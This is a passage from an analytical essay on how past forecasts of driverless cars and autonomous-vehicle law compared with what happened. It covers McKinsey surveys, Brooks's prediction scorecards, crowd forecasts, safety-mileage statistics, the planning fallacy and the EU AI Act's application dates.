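The push for reform has come after the verdicts. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the Key Largo judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, much as Marchant and Lindor warned. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems had died in committee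 that March (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

Britain changed its liability law before it had any self-driving cars to apply it to. Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The rule took effect in April 2021 and removed much of the uncertainty that American lawyers complained about, but more than five years later Britain still has no driverless service.

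## Repeated surveys and scored predictions

A single survey records what people expected in one year. If researchers ask similar people the same question two years later, they can use the change in the answers to calculate a slip rate for a whole industry rather than for one outspoken executive. Such a survey also includes cautious people whom journalists rarely quote. Because the organisers publish only combined answers, participants don't have to defend a launch date afterwards.

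### McKinsey's three surveys

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed people who work on self-driving vehicles three times, in 2021, the summer of 2023 and January 2025. The 2021 survey covered 75 executives from carmakers, suppliers, transport firms and software companies, according to McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* The 2025 survey had 91 respondents, with 43 from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*. The 2023 dates in the table are the ones McKinsey used for comparison in 2025.

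| Event | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 motorway driving in private cars | 2024 or 2025 | No date in the article | No date in the article | None from the major carmakers |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | No date in the article | 2030 | 2032 | None from the major carmakers |
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 | 2030 | Over 400,000 Waymo rides a week since February |
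| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later, between depots | 2031 | 2032 | Aurora began in 2025, then put an observer back in the cab |

Across all uses, the dates moved back by two to three years on average between 2021 and 2023, according to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. That is a slip rate of 1 to 1.5, so people in the industry thought the cars were no nearer than they had been two years before, and possibly further away. Between 2023 and 2025 the dates moved back by another one to two years, according to McKinsey's *Where to next?*

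From the 2023 survey to the 2025 survey, forecasts moved back one year for robotaxis and two years for city driving in private cars. The surveys were about a year and a half apart, from the summer of 2023 to January 2025, so the slip rates are roughly 0.7 and 1.3. Treating the gap as two years would give rates of 0.5 and 1.

The robotaxi rate is also uncertain because McKinsey's 2023 article said large-scale service would come "by 2030", while its 2025 article gives the 2023 answer as 2029. Neither article explains the difference. "By 2030" could mean before 2030 begins, which would make the two dates the same. McKinsey may also have rounded an average differently, or recalculated it when working out a global figure for 2025. If respondents in 2023 meant 2030, the date did not slip. The two-year shift for private cars doesn't have this problem.

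The dates could also have moved because the sample changed, even if nobody changed their mind. In 2021, people from start-ups gave earlier dates than people from established companies, so a later sample with fewer people from start-ups would look more pessimistic. Ford closed Argo AI before the 2023 survey, and GM stopped funding Cruise's service a month before the 2025 survey, so some of the people most likely to be optimistic may have left the industry. McKinsey chose whom to survey, and it advises companies on self-driving technology.

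The respondents' forecasts were too early for private cars and much more accurate for robotaxis. Waymo reached large scale in April 2025 or by February 2026, depending on the threshold, so the 2021 answer of "2026 or later" was either right or less than a year too late. Later groups moved away from that date even though it was proving accurate. McKinsey's 2025 article reports more than 700,000 fully autonomous rides a week, about 450,000 of them in the United States, yet puts large-scale service in 2030. It means a "global rollout", which is a higher standard, and its respondents expected robotaxis to take three to seven years to reach all regions. Still, the slip-rate correction can easily mislead. Applied to the 2025 answer, it divides five years by 1 − 0.5 to get ten, which moves the forecast to 2035 even though two countries already had large-scale service.

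In both 2021 and 2023, about 60% of respondents named regulation as the biggest bottleneck to adoption, while the share naming technology rose from 26% to 32%. The emphasis on regulation fits poorly with the experience of Germany, Texas and Nevada, which gave legal permission years before any service began. In 2025 McKinsey instead asked about "pain points" in development, and respondents put cost first, with regulation and liability in the middle. They may have changed their minds, but the question had also changed from what was holding back adoption to what was difficult in their own work.

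### Rodney Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He thought the public expected too much too soon. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions, with dates attached, about cars, artificial intelligence and spaceflight, and promised to score them every January until 2050.

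Brooks used two kinds of date. A prediction of "no earlier than 2021" is wrong if the event happens before 2021, and a prediction of "by 2031" is wrong if it has not happened by then. Some predictions have both, which sets a window, and others are marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) colours accurate dates green, overly pessimistic dates red and overly optimistic dates blue.

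A "no earlier than" date is fairly safe for a sceptic, because it is still correct if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and he was right. But he admitted that he had expected driverless cars to reach freeways by way of such lanes, and that nobody seemed to be working on them. His only self-driving prediction with a "by" date is that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that date is in "grave danger".

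Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In the summer of 2026, in his latest marking, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he scored this as correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of the year and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo had 15 by the end of October. The 15 more it lists as "up next" would bring it to 30, still well short of 50, so the early mark looks safe.

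Another prediction has been harder to score. Brooks said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He put the prediction in a category he had added, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but differ from what everyone was promised, rather than marking himself wrong. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo's cars still call on remote staff and choose where to stop, rarely dropping him right at his house.

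In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion calvinfo opened on the technology forum Hacker News, the user bhelkey called this "heavy handed rules lawyering" and noted that in 2024 Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California, and Zoox about 28,000. But a disengagement is when a human takes over the driving during a test, and Brooks objects to remote staff giving the car instructions. He wrote that the cars were believed to need such help every few miles. The Californian figures for the third quarter of 2026 average one instance of remote help every 206 miles. So Brooks is right that the cars still need people, but they need them much less often than he supposed.

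Brooks also scores his predictions inconsistently. He agreed to count services with remote staff for the 50-city prediction because the common definition had changed. If he did the same for the 2032 prediction, his only remaining defence would be that Waymo chooses the exact kerb where passengers get in and out. Most passengers would probably say he was wrong by about eight years.

Brooks has also been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was not on a path to a real service and was years from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. By that autumn Tesla was running driverless taxis in several cities and had Cybercabs in Austin. His broader forecast, which runs until 2036, is that only Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.

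Brooks keeps a list, based on a 2017 snapshot, of 20 forecasts by the executives he was arguing with. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts all 18 as missed.

### Crowds with written questions

Forecasting sites ask many people for probabilities and combine the answers. Because the forecast is a number, anyone can score it. The simplest measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

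The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran an early academic exercise of this kind with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, report that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts between July 2017 and August 2018. Eight of the 17 questions were about self-driving cars. Each had a deadline and an answer that the organisers could check in public sources.

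Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has asked similar questions since 2015. The table gives the crowd's final forecasts for the Wharton question it got most wrong and for six Metaculus questions.

| Question | Open for forecasts | Crowd's forecast | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous cars by 2018? | December 2015 to March 2016 | 35% | No |
| Half of new US cars fully autonomous: when? | January 2017 to January 2020 | December 2031 | Not yet resolved |
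| Waymo opens a driverless service to the public before July 2018? | November 2017 to March 2018 | 15% | Yes |
| Level 3 cars commercially available: when? | From 2020 | October 2022 | April 2021 |
| Driverless cars commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024? | November 2020 to May 2024 | 1% | No |
| A Tesla demonstrates full autonomy before the end of 2021? | May to October 2021 | 1% | No |
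| An ordinary person can take a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour on 1 January 2024? | December 2022 to December 2023 | 1% | No |

The 1% forecasts are less impressive than they look, because the crowd could keep updating until close to the deadline. *Longbets series* (Barnett, 2020) kept the Las Vegas question open until the last day, and *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (Metaculus, 2022) closed the day before the ride would have had to happen. *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021) is a slightly better test, because it closed two months before the deadline. Musk had been extremely confident the previous December that Tesla would reach level 5 that year.

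The hardest test was *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), which closed in March 2016, almost two years before anyone knew the answer. The 198 forecasters had just heard Musk promise complete autonomy in about two years. Their 35% forecast had a Brier score of 0.12, while a forecast of 100%, based on Musk's promise, would have scored 1. But 35% was still high for something that, in private cars, hasn't happened by the end of 2026.

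The crowd's 15% forecast on Wharton's Waymo question received a poor score of 0.72. The organisers resolved the question as Yes on 13 March 2018, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's history, since the general public could not ride without a safety driver until October 2020. If a stricter judge had resolved it as No, the same forecast would have scored 0.02. Written criteria can still be worded loosely enough for people to dispute the outcome.

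Judges also disagreed about the October 2020 launch. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* (2020) counted level 4 as commercially available from 20 October 2020, presumably because of Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs. A few weeks later, Brooks refused to count the same service because Waymo still had remote overseers. For level 3, the Metaculus forecasters' median date was 18 months after the official result, and they gave less than a one-in-four chance of level 3 arriving that early.

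The crowd did better on Wharton's other questions. One asked whether the president would sign legislation before 1 January 2018 to raise the number of cars exempt from federal standards. No such law passed, and by the end the crowd had predicted this. Kapoor and colleagues found that the consensus was still wrong just before resolution on only two of the 17 questions, one about Waymo and one about deliveries of Tesla's Model 3. Forecasters were too optimistic in the first half of six of the eight self-driving questions, but they usually corrected themselves later.

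The answer to another question showed how little a new rule can change at first. Wharton asked how many manufacturers would hold a permit under California's driverless-testing rules by 1 July 2018, three months after the rules took effect, and none did.

### Who came closer, and on which events

Sceptics made the best forecasts about private cars. The carmakers' dates failed, and so did the date the anonymous executives gave in 2021 for motorway driving, even though they spoke after the Tempe crash and several companies' retreats. Crowds were no more reliable over long periods. The 242 people who answered Metaculus' *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* (2017) settled on December 2031. That date now looks several years too early, because 49% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected the mass market in 2035 to centre on advanced driver assistance, with the human still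 responsible.

The programmer John Carmack has a $10,000 charity bet with Jeff Atwood that level 5 cars, the most demanding version of self-driving, will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. The terms, which Atwood published as codinghorror in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, require a car that can do all the driving in all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies. In autumn 2025 the Metaculus median for level 5 was August 2029, which slightly favours Carmack, but no company claimed to have such a car, and Atwood looks more likely to win.

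For a taxi service in one city, the ranking of forecasts reverses. GM's service started two and a half years late and was much smaller than the company had forecast. Brooks's predicted date of 2032 was about eight years too late, on the ordinary reading of his prediction. People who were skeptical about self-driving cars for sale to the public often failed to foresee how soon a company could run taxis in places it chose.

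The 2021 executives did best on large-scale taxi service, where public promises had been a little over four years early at the median. This was partly because they answered "or later", which protected them as "no earlier than" protected Brooks. Crowd forecasts of taxi service have also moved with events. *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020) had a median forecast of late December 2026 in January 2025. By November 2025 the median for any service was 10 October 2026. The crowd's date thus seems to have moved earlier just after McKinsey's respondents moved theirs back, though the change is only suggestive because the January figure may refer to one company rather than all of them.

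Wharton's question about exemptions is essentially the only evidence on legislation. The crowd ended up right while Foley & Lardner was telling clients to prepare for a federal law. But the forecasters were predicting only five months ahead and could follow the bills as they stalled, whereas the law firm was advising on "2018 and beyond" and had to guess years ahead.

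## The sources of error

The errors in these forecasts fall into two groups. People who predicted when driverless cars would arrive misjudged the engineering or their own schedules, or used terms that could be read in several ways. People who predicted laws usually understood the bills but misjudged what had to happen before and after the vote. The groups overlap, since ministers also predicted when the cars would arrive and carmakers also predicted what regulators would do. Most of the warning signs were visible when the forecasts were made.

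### Rare situations after a good demonstration

Google's car drove Steve Mahan through Austin in October 2015, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until five years later. A good demonstration shows little of the remaining work because it includes few of the situations that cause trouble.

*Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Lyft's self-driving unit, describes a "long tail" of events, such as road closures, accidents and other drivers breaking the rules, which are individually rare but numerous together. At the time, neural networks usually recognised what was around the car, while engineers wrote most of the rules for how it should respond. For each new situation, engineers had to add rules and rebalance the old ones. Moving to another city could take person-years of retuning, and testing a change on the road took days or weeks.

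Progress also makes the remaining faults harder to find. Suppose 100 test cars drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 60,000 miles a day. If they make a serious mistake every 1,000 miles, the engineers have 60 mistakes a day to study. Once the rate falls to one in a million miles, they wait almost 17 days for each mistake.

In March 2023, nine months after Cruise began charging for driverless rides, one of its cars hit the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct laser readings. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes the crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* and argues that such failures are hard to predict because nobody can model every possibility.

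Human intuition is a poor guide to which situations will be difficult for self-driving cars. Henry Liu, who leads a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, says that about 95% of the situations in which these cars crash or hand over control are routine for people (quoted in Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses a related mistake, the "first-step fallacy", which treats any advance as progress along a continuous path to the final goal. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. His comparison is too harsh on driverless taxis, because Mahan's ride did lead to a working service, but forecasters underestimated how much work remained.

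The warning sign is a forecast that describes a successful drive but not how often the car fails. A sceptic could have asked how many miles the car went between failures, how far that was from a human driver's record, and how fast the gap was closing.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Fatal crashes are extremely rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. Their assumptions about fleets are out of date, but their arithmetic still holds.

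In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of getting through one mile without a death was therefore R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the chance of getting through n miles without one was R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company needs a test so long that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death:

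Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving without a break at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take far longer, unless the test counted something more common than deaths.

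| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

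Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than half of one percent of the 275 million needed to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Anyone who promised large numbers of cars for 2020 did so before the company could make that comparison. No regulator required it, and Waymo opened to the public long before its cars had driven that far. The calculation helps explain why cautious companies kept asking for more testing, but it is weaker evidence that the missing miles stopped them from launching.

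Fleets have since grown beyond the 2016 assumptions. Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, up from the 220 million that Quartz (2026) gave for the end of March. At 50 million miles a quarter, the company would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

For ordinary crashes, the evidence now clearly favours driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, so IIHS first removed crashes that people would not normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a crash rate 68% below the human rate, and 81% below for crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4%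 higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis of its longer record found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

There have still been too few deaths to judge Waymo's safety by deaths alone. After 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they directly caused. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, points out in Zipper's article that dividing crashes by miles gives a worse rate than the American average of roughly one death per 80 million miles. But two crashes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a sixth of that average to more than four times it. Waymo's safety research director agrees that the company has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, thinks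 a clear comparison will need about 2 billion miles. Waymo would reach that total in early 2035 at its spring 2026 pace, or sooner if its fleet grows.

Some of the miles are also easier than the ones people drive. Liu notes that most were on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and Koopman notes that about half of the miles in California were driven with no passenger who could be injured. Waymo also changes its software often, so the early miles may not reflect how its current cars drive.

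### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to believe their own project will go to plan even when they know most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) on university students, whose projects are small enough to check.

The first experiment followed 37 psychology students in Canada who were nearly finished with an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned them and asked for their best estimate of when they would submit, then for the date if everything went as well as possible and the date if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

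| Estimate | Average prediction | Average actual time | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

Even the pessimistic dates were a week too early on average, and the averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

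In the second experiment, 104 students each named a piece of academic work and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, they expected the academic work to take 5.8 days, and it took 10.7. They were on average 74% sure of meeting their dates for it, but only 37% did. Some of the students were told that the purpose was to compare their predictions with the results, and they were just as optimistic as the others.

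In the third experiment, 78 students thought aloud as they made a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for finishing the work, 3% were about what might go wrong and 7% were about past projects. Most could remember finishing something late, but they tended to blame temporary and specific causes, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness.

The fourth experiment tested a remedy. 123 students got a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when they finished. Students with no special instructions predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, but this hardly helped. A third group also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed that pattern, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished by the time they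 had predicted, compared with 29% of the first group. But their individual predictions were still off by 1.9 days on average, about the same as everyone else's, though they were no longer mostly too early.

In a fifth experiment, observers predicted when somebody else would finish. They relied more on the person's past and overestimated the time. Outsiders' self-driving forecasts show the same pattern, since Brooks and GlobalData both expected taxi services years later than they came.

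The clearest case of the fallacy is Tesla's repeated target dates for customers' cars to drive without supervision. Musk based each new date on the work he thought remained, and he often named regulators, an outside cause, as the last obstacle. A forecaster could have spotted the problem by checking whether a new date took into account how long earlier steps had taken, or whether the explanation for the last delay applied only to that delay.

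### Past projects as a guide

The usual remedy is to look at how similar projects turned out. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. The forecaster collects a reference class of comparable projects, works out the distribution of an outcome such as cost or duration, and compares the new project with it. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues applied a simpler version to a large sample of projects, comparing predicted costs with actual ones.

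Three of the famous delays that Buehler and colleagues cite show how the arithmetic works for dates:

- Canada promised British Columbia a railway within ten years and took 14, or 1.4 times as long.
- Sydney's opera house was due about six years after the first estimates and took 16, or 2.7 times as long.
- Montreal's mayor promised a retractable stadium roof in seven years and the city took 20, or 2.9 times as long.

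Someone using this reference class to plan a seven-year project would multiply by the middle figure, 2.7, and expect about 19 years. But the class is a bad one because writers remember these projects for being late, just as compilations of failed self-driving forecasts leave out the forecasts that came true.

The same calculation works for the five forecasts that GM, Musk, Lyft, Uber and Baidu made of large-scale driverless service. If Waymo's 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025 count as the event, the wait was 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as forecast, with a median of about 3. All five forecasts concern the same event, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

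Organisations did better when they forecast their own work. Foxx's department published its guidance after eight months instead of six, and the British Law Commissions took almost four years instead of three, so both took about 1.3 times as long as planned. California's Department of Motor Vehicles spent almost two and a half times as long on its driverless rules as the law allowed, because it had to set a standard for cars that no company could yet show it. These ratios are rough because there are so few cases, but it seems worth asking how many other people have to finish something before the forecaster can.

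Reference classes can also overcorrect. The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises asking how long similar projects took and accepting the answer. Students in the fourth experiment remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline. If they had predicted that, their average forecast would have been about nine days for work that took less than seven, a larger error than the students who had no help made. The slip-rate corrections have the same weakness, which is why they gave such late dates for Tesla and the British government. Forecasters should start from a base rate and adjust it for evidence such as a working service.

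### Dates for investors and rivals

Some forecasters deliberately give dates that are too early. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of public works may understate a project's time and cost on purpose so that they can win political approval. Carmakers have a similar motive when they want money from investors and their competitors have already named a year.

In 2016 six companies chose 2020 or 2021 for at least a first step toward self-driving cars. They had different cars, budgets and target cities, so separate engineering estimates would probably have varied more. Jain and colleagues list three forecasts, made by Google's Sergey Brin in 2012, Sam Altman in 2015 and Ford's self-driving team in 2016, that each put the cars four or five years away. A date that far off is close enough to justify spending but too distant for anyone to check soon.

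It is hard to tell sincere optimism from salesmanship, but McKinsey's surveys help. Executives who answered anonymously in 2021 still predicted self-driving private cars too early, which suggests that much of the optimism was real. Ford's 2021 date looks more like a promise than a forecast, since Hackett admitted in 2019 that the company had expected the cars too soon but kept the date.

A forecast date deserves less weight if the speaker gives it at an investor event, if it matches a rival's date, if it comes with no intermediate steps to check, or if the speaker loses nothing by missing it.

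### Vague events and lost conditions

Mitchell's list of failed forecasts includes a 2016 *Business Insider* headline that predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. The forecast may not have been far wrong if "self-driving" meant level 2 systems, which carmakers were selling widely, but it was wrong by nearly 10 million if it meant driverless cars. People keep using vague words because the speaker and the audience can each imagine the event they prefer.

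Product names can also make forecasts vague. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" before showing that it understood anything. "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's name for a system that the driver must supervise, is a similar case. A forecaster can test a sentence for vagueness by trying to write its resolution criteria. If two careful people would write different criteria, the sentence contains more than one forecast.

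Other forecasts start with clear limits, but people leave these out when they repeat the forecasts, because conditions take up space and weaken a headline. Ford's forecast lost its "predefined area" condition this way. The most influential case is probably the statistic that human drivers cause 94% of crashes, which people used to suggest that automation could prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from NHTSA, which had warned that the driver's error was the last event in a chain and was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Cummings points out that bad lighting and road design may also have contributed. Kalra and Paddock repeated a version of the claim without the warning.

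Their own result also lost a condition when it was repeated. They wrote that proving the cars' reliability "in terms of fatalities and injuries" would take hundreds of millions of miles or more, but the version Zipper quotes refers only to "safety". A reader of that version might think the IIHS study had refuted them, but the study measured mostly less serious crashes. Retellings are bolder than their sources often enough that a forecaster should find the original claim before scoring or using it.

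### Three errors about law

The first legal error is to assume that a law takes effect when it is enacted. A vote happens on a known day and the press covers it, while government departments carry out the later steps over several years. Companies could not apply for a permit under Britain's 2024 Act, for example, until two years after it passed. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by reading the section on commencement or application dates. If that section leaves the date to ministers, the vote does not settle when the law will take effect.

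The second error is to ignore secondary legislation. Legislators often delegate the questions they could not answer themselves, so an agency may start with the hardest ones. It may also lack the people to answer them. Cummings wrote in 2023 that American transport departments did not have enough staff who understood the technology.

American agencies often miss the deadlines that Congress sets for such rules. A 1985 study by two environmental policy institutes found that the Environmental Protection Agency had fully met only about 14% of its deadlines in environmental laws. In 2013, three years after the Dodd-Frank Act reformed financial regulation, the law firm Davis Polk found that agencies had missed about three-fifths of the rule-making deadlines that had passed. These laws gave regulators an unusually large number of rules to write at once, so agencies may miss a smaller share of deadlines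 under other laws. The figures also count a rule that is a month late the same as one that is five years late.

Students did much better with deadlines. In the second experiment, 81% of those with a deadline for their academic work met it, although most still finished later than they had predicted. One likely reason is that a late student loses marks, while a late agency often faces no consequences until somebody sues, and even then a court may set a new date. California's three-year delay fits this explanation. A forecaster can check how many rules an act requires, how many already exist in draft, and what happens to the agency if it is late.

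The third error is to count supporters and overlook the people who can block a proposal. A bill must pass every stage, so an opponent may need to stop it at only one. Foley & Lardner's forecast of a federal law relied on the early votes, but a few senators kept AV START from a vote after its committee had approved it unanimously. A better check would have been to list everyone who could stop the bill and see whether each had publicly accepted its final text. For a service in London, the list would include Transport for London, which can refuse consent even if ministers want the service.

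### Did regulation delay the cars?

The fourth legal error is to assume that the lack of a suitable law was the obstacle. Zipper's article disputes a popular version of this view, that self-driving cars would transform road safety if American regulators got out of the way. Most of the people McKinsey surveyed in 2021 and 2023 also thought regulation was the main obstacle. This explanation is easy to believe because outsiders can read a law but can't see how often a company's car fails in private tests. It also suits companies, since it places the cause of the delay outside their control.

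If the law were the last obstacle, service would begin soon after the law changed. That happened with the carts in Eiheiji, which were already running, but not in Germany or in the American states that permitted driverless cars in 2017 and 2018, where people waited years for service.

The order in which Waymo has opened cities does not follow the strictness of their laws. Texas has allowed driverless cars throughout the state since 2017, but Waymo began limited operation in Austin in 2024, according to IIHS, and carried its first public riders in Dallas and Houston only in February 2026. Nevada also gave permission in 2017, but in August 2026 Waymo was still asking people in Las Vegas to register their interest. It had opened in San Francisco in 2022, under California's much stricter system.

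Uncertainty about legal risk may have made companies cautious even where their cars were legal. A company in Texas could still face lawsuits, and a state could suspend it after a crash, as California suspended Cruise. Audi's decision to leave its level 3 system out of American cars supports this version of the regulation explanation. But American liability law changed little between 2017 and 2026, while the cars changed far more and Waymo went from no public driverless service to 15 cities.

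Cummings urged a Senate committee in 2016 to regulate artificial intelligence in vehicles, and seven years later she wrote that this still wasn't happening, partly because of industry pressure. Her account is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy federal regulation held the companies back, although a lack of rules can also deter a cautious manufacturer.

Regulation did delay some things. Zoox, for example, could not charge for rides until federal regulators had approved its vehicles. That is consistent with a simple model in which service can begin only when both the car and the law are ready. For most of the 2010s the cars were not ready, so passing a law sooner would have changed little. Now that several companies have working cars, the law will more often be the cause of delay. A company with a finished product waiting for permission would be a sign of this. California had no such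 company in 2015, and in London none of the three prospective operators had formally applied by mid-October 2026.

### Which errors fit which forecasters

Rare situations and the planning fallacy best explain the industry's errors. They account for why executives' forecasts were too early whether made anonymously or in public, and why the biggest misses were for cars that would have to work wherever their owners lived. Promises to investors explain why companies kept some dates after their own managers had begun to doubt them, and why so many companies chose the same years.

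The planning fallacy doesn't explain the lawyers' errors well, because they were forecasting what Congress would do rather than their own work. If they had behaved like the observers in the fifth experiment, they would have predicted dates that were too late. Foley & Lardner counted support for legislation but missed the groups that could block it. Many lawyers also assumed that self-driving cars needed a new law or new liability rules first, which is understandable given the work they do for clients. Smith avoided this mistake by checking whether the cars were already legal.

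Governments were modestly late on work they controlled, such as guidance and law reform, and much later when agencies had to write rules for technology that did not yet work. Their least accurate forecasts were for the cars themselves. Hammond and Foxx both predicted 2021, in line with the dates carmakers were announcing, so both men had probably adopted the industry's optimism along with its dates.

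## The European Union's AI Act and its moving dates

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, with a separate application date for each group of duties. Some of those dates stayed the same, while others moved by a year or more, so a forecaster can compare the two within a single law.

### What people expected in 2021

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. The questions and answers that accompanied the proposal, reprinted in EACCNY's *New rules for Artificial Intelligence*, listed the remaining steps without dates. But on its web page about the proposal, the Commission said it thought the rules could apply to companies in the second half of 2024 at the earliest, if the technical standards were ready by then.

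Lawyers also forecast the Act's timing. Modrall (2021), in *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, expected a legislative battle "lasting at least until 2022". The law firm Freshfields, in *The EU's proposed AI Regulation*, allowed 18 to 24 months for negotiations and thought the Act could "theoretically" apply from early or mid-2024.

Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, almost 32 months after the proposal, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Modrall's "at least until 2022" was correct but imprecise, and Freshfields' upper limit was nearly eight months too short. The first duties applied in February 2025, about seven months after mid-2024. The duties on "high-risk" systems, which were the core of the proposal, are now due in December 2027.

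The proposal also changed during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 answers describe four levels of risk and do not mention general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power today's chatbots. Legislators added duties for those models later, so a forecast based on the 2021 proposal would have missed the Act's main rules for frontier AI.

Forecasts improved once the text was nearly final. On 13 March 2024, the day Parliament voted, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, expected the first prohibitions to apply that December. They applied on 2 February 2025, two months late, because the final checks and publication took longer than expected. In Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, written before the Act entered into force, the firm gave ranges for four dates:

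- entry into force by the third quarter of 2024;
- prohibitions by the first quarter of 2025;
- duties on general-purpose models by the third quarter of 2025;
- most high-risk duties by the third quarter of 2026.

The first three were right. The fourth was a correct reading of the law at the time, but it is now off by 16 months.

### How far the dates moved

The table compares the dates in the 2024 text, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces, with those in the amended *Article 113* and the transitional rules.

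| Part of the Act | Date in the 2024 text | Date after the 2026 amendments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
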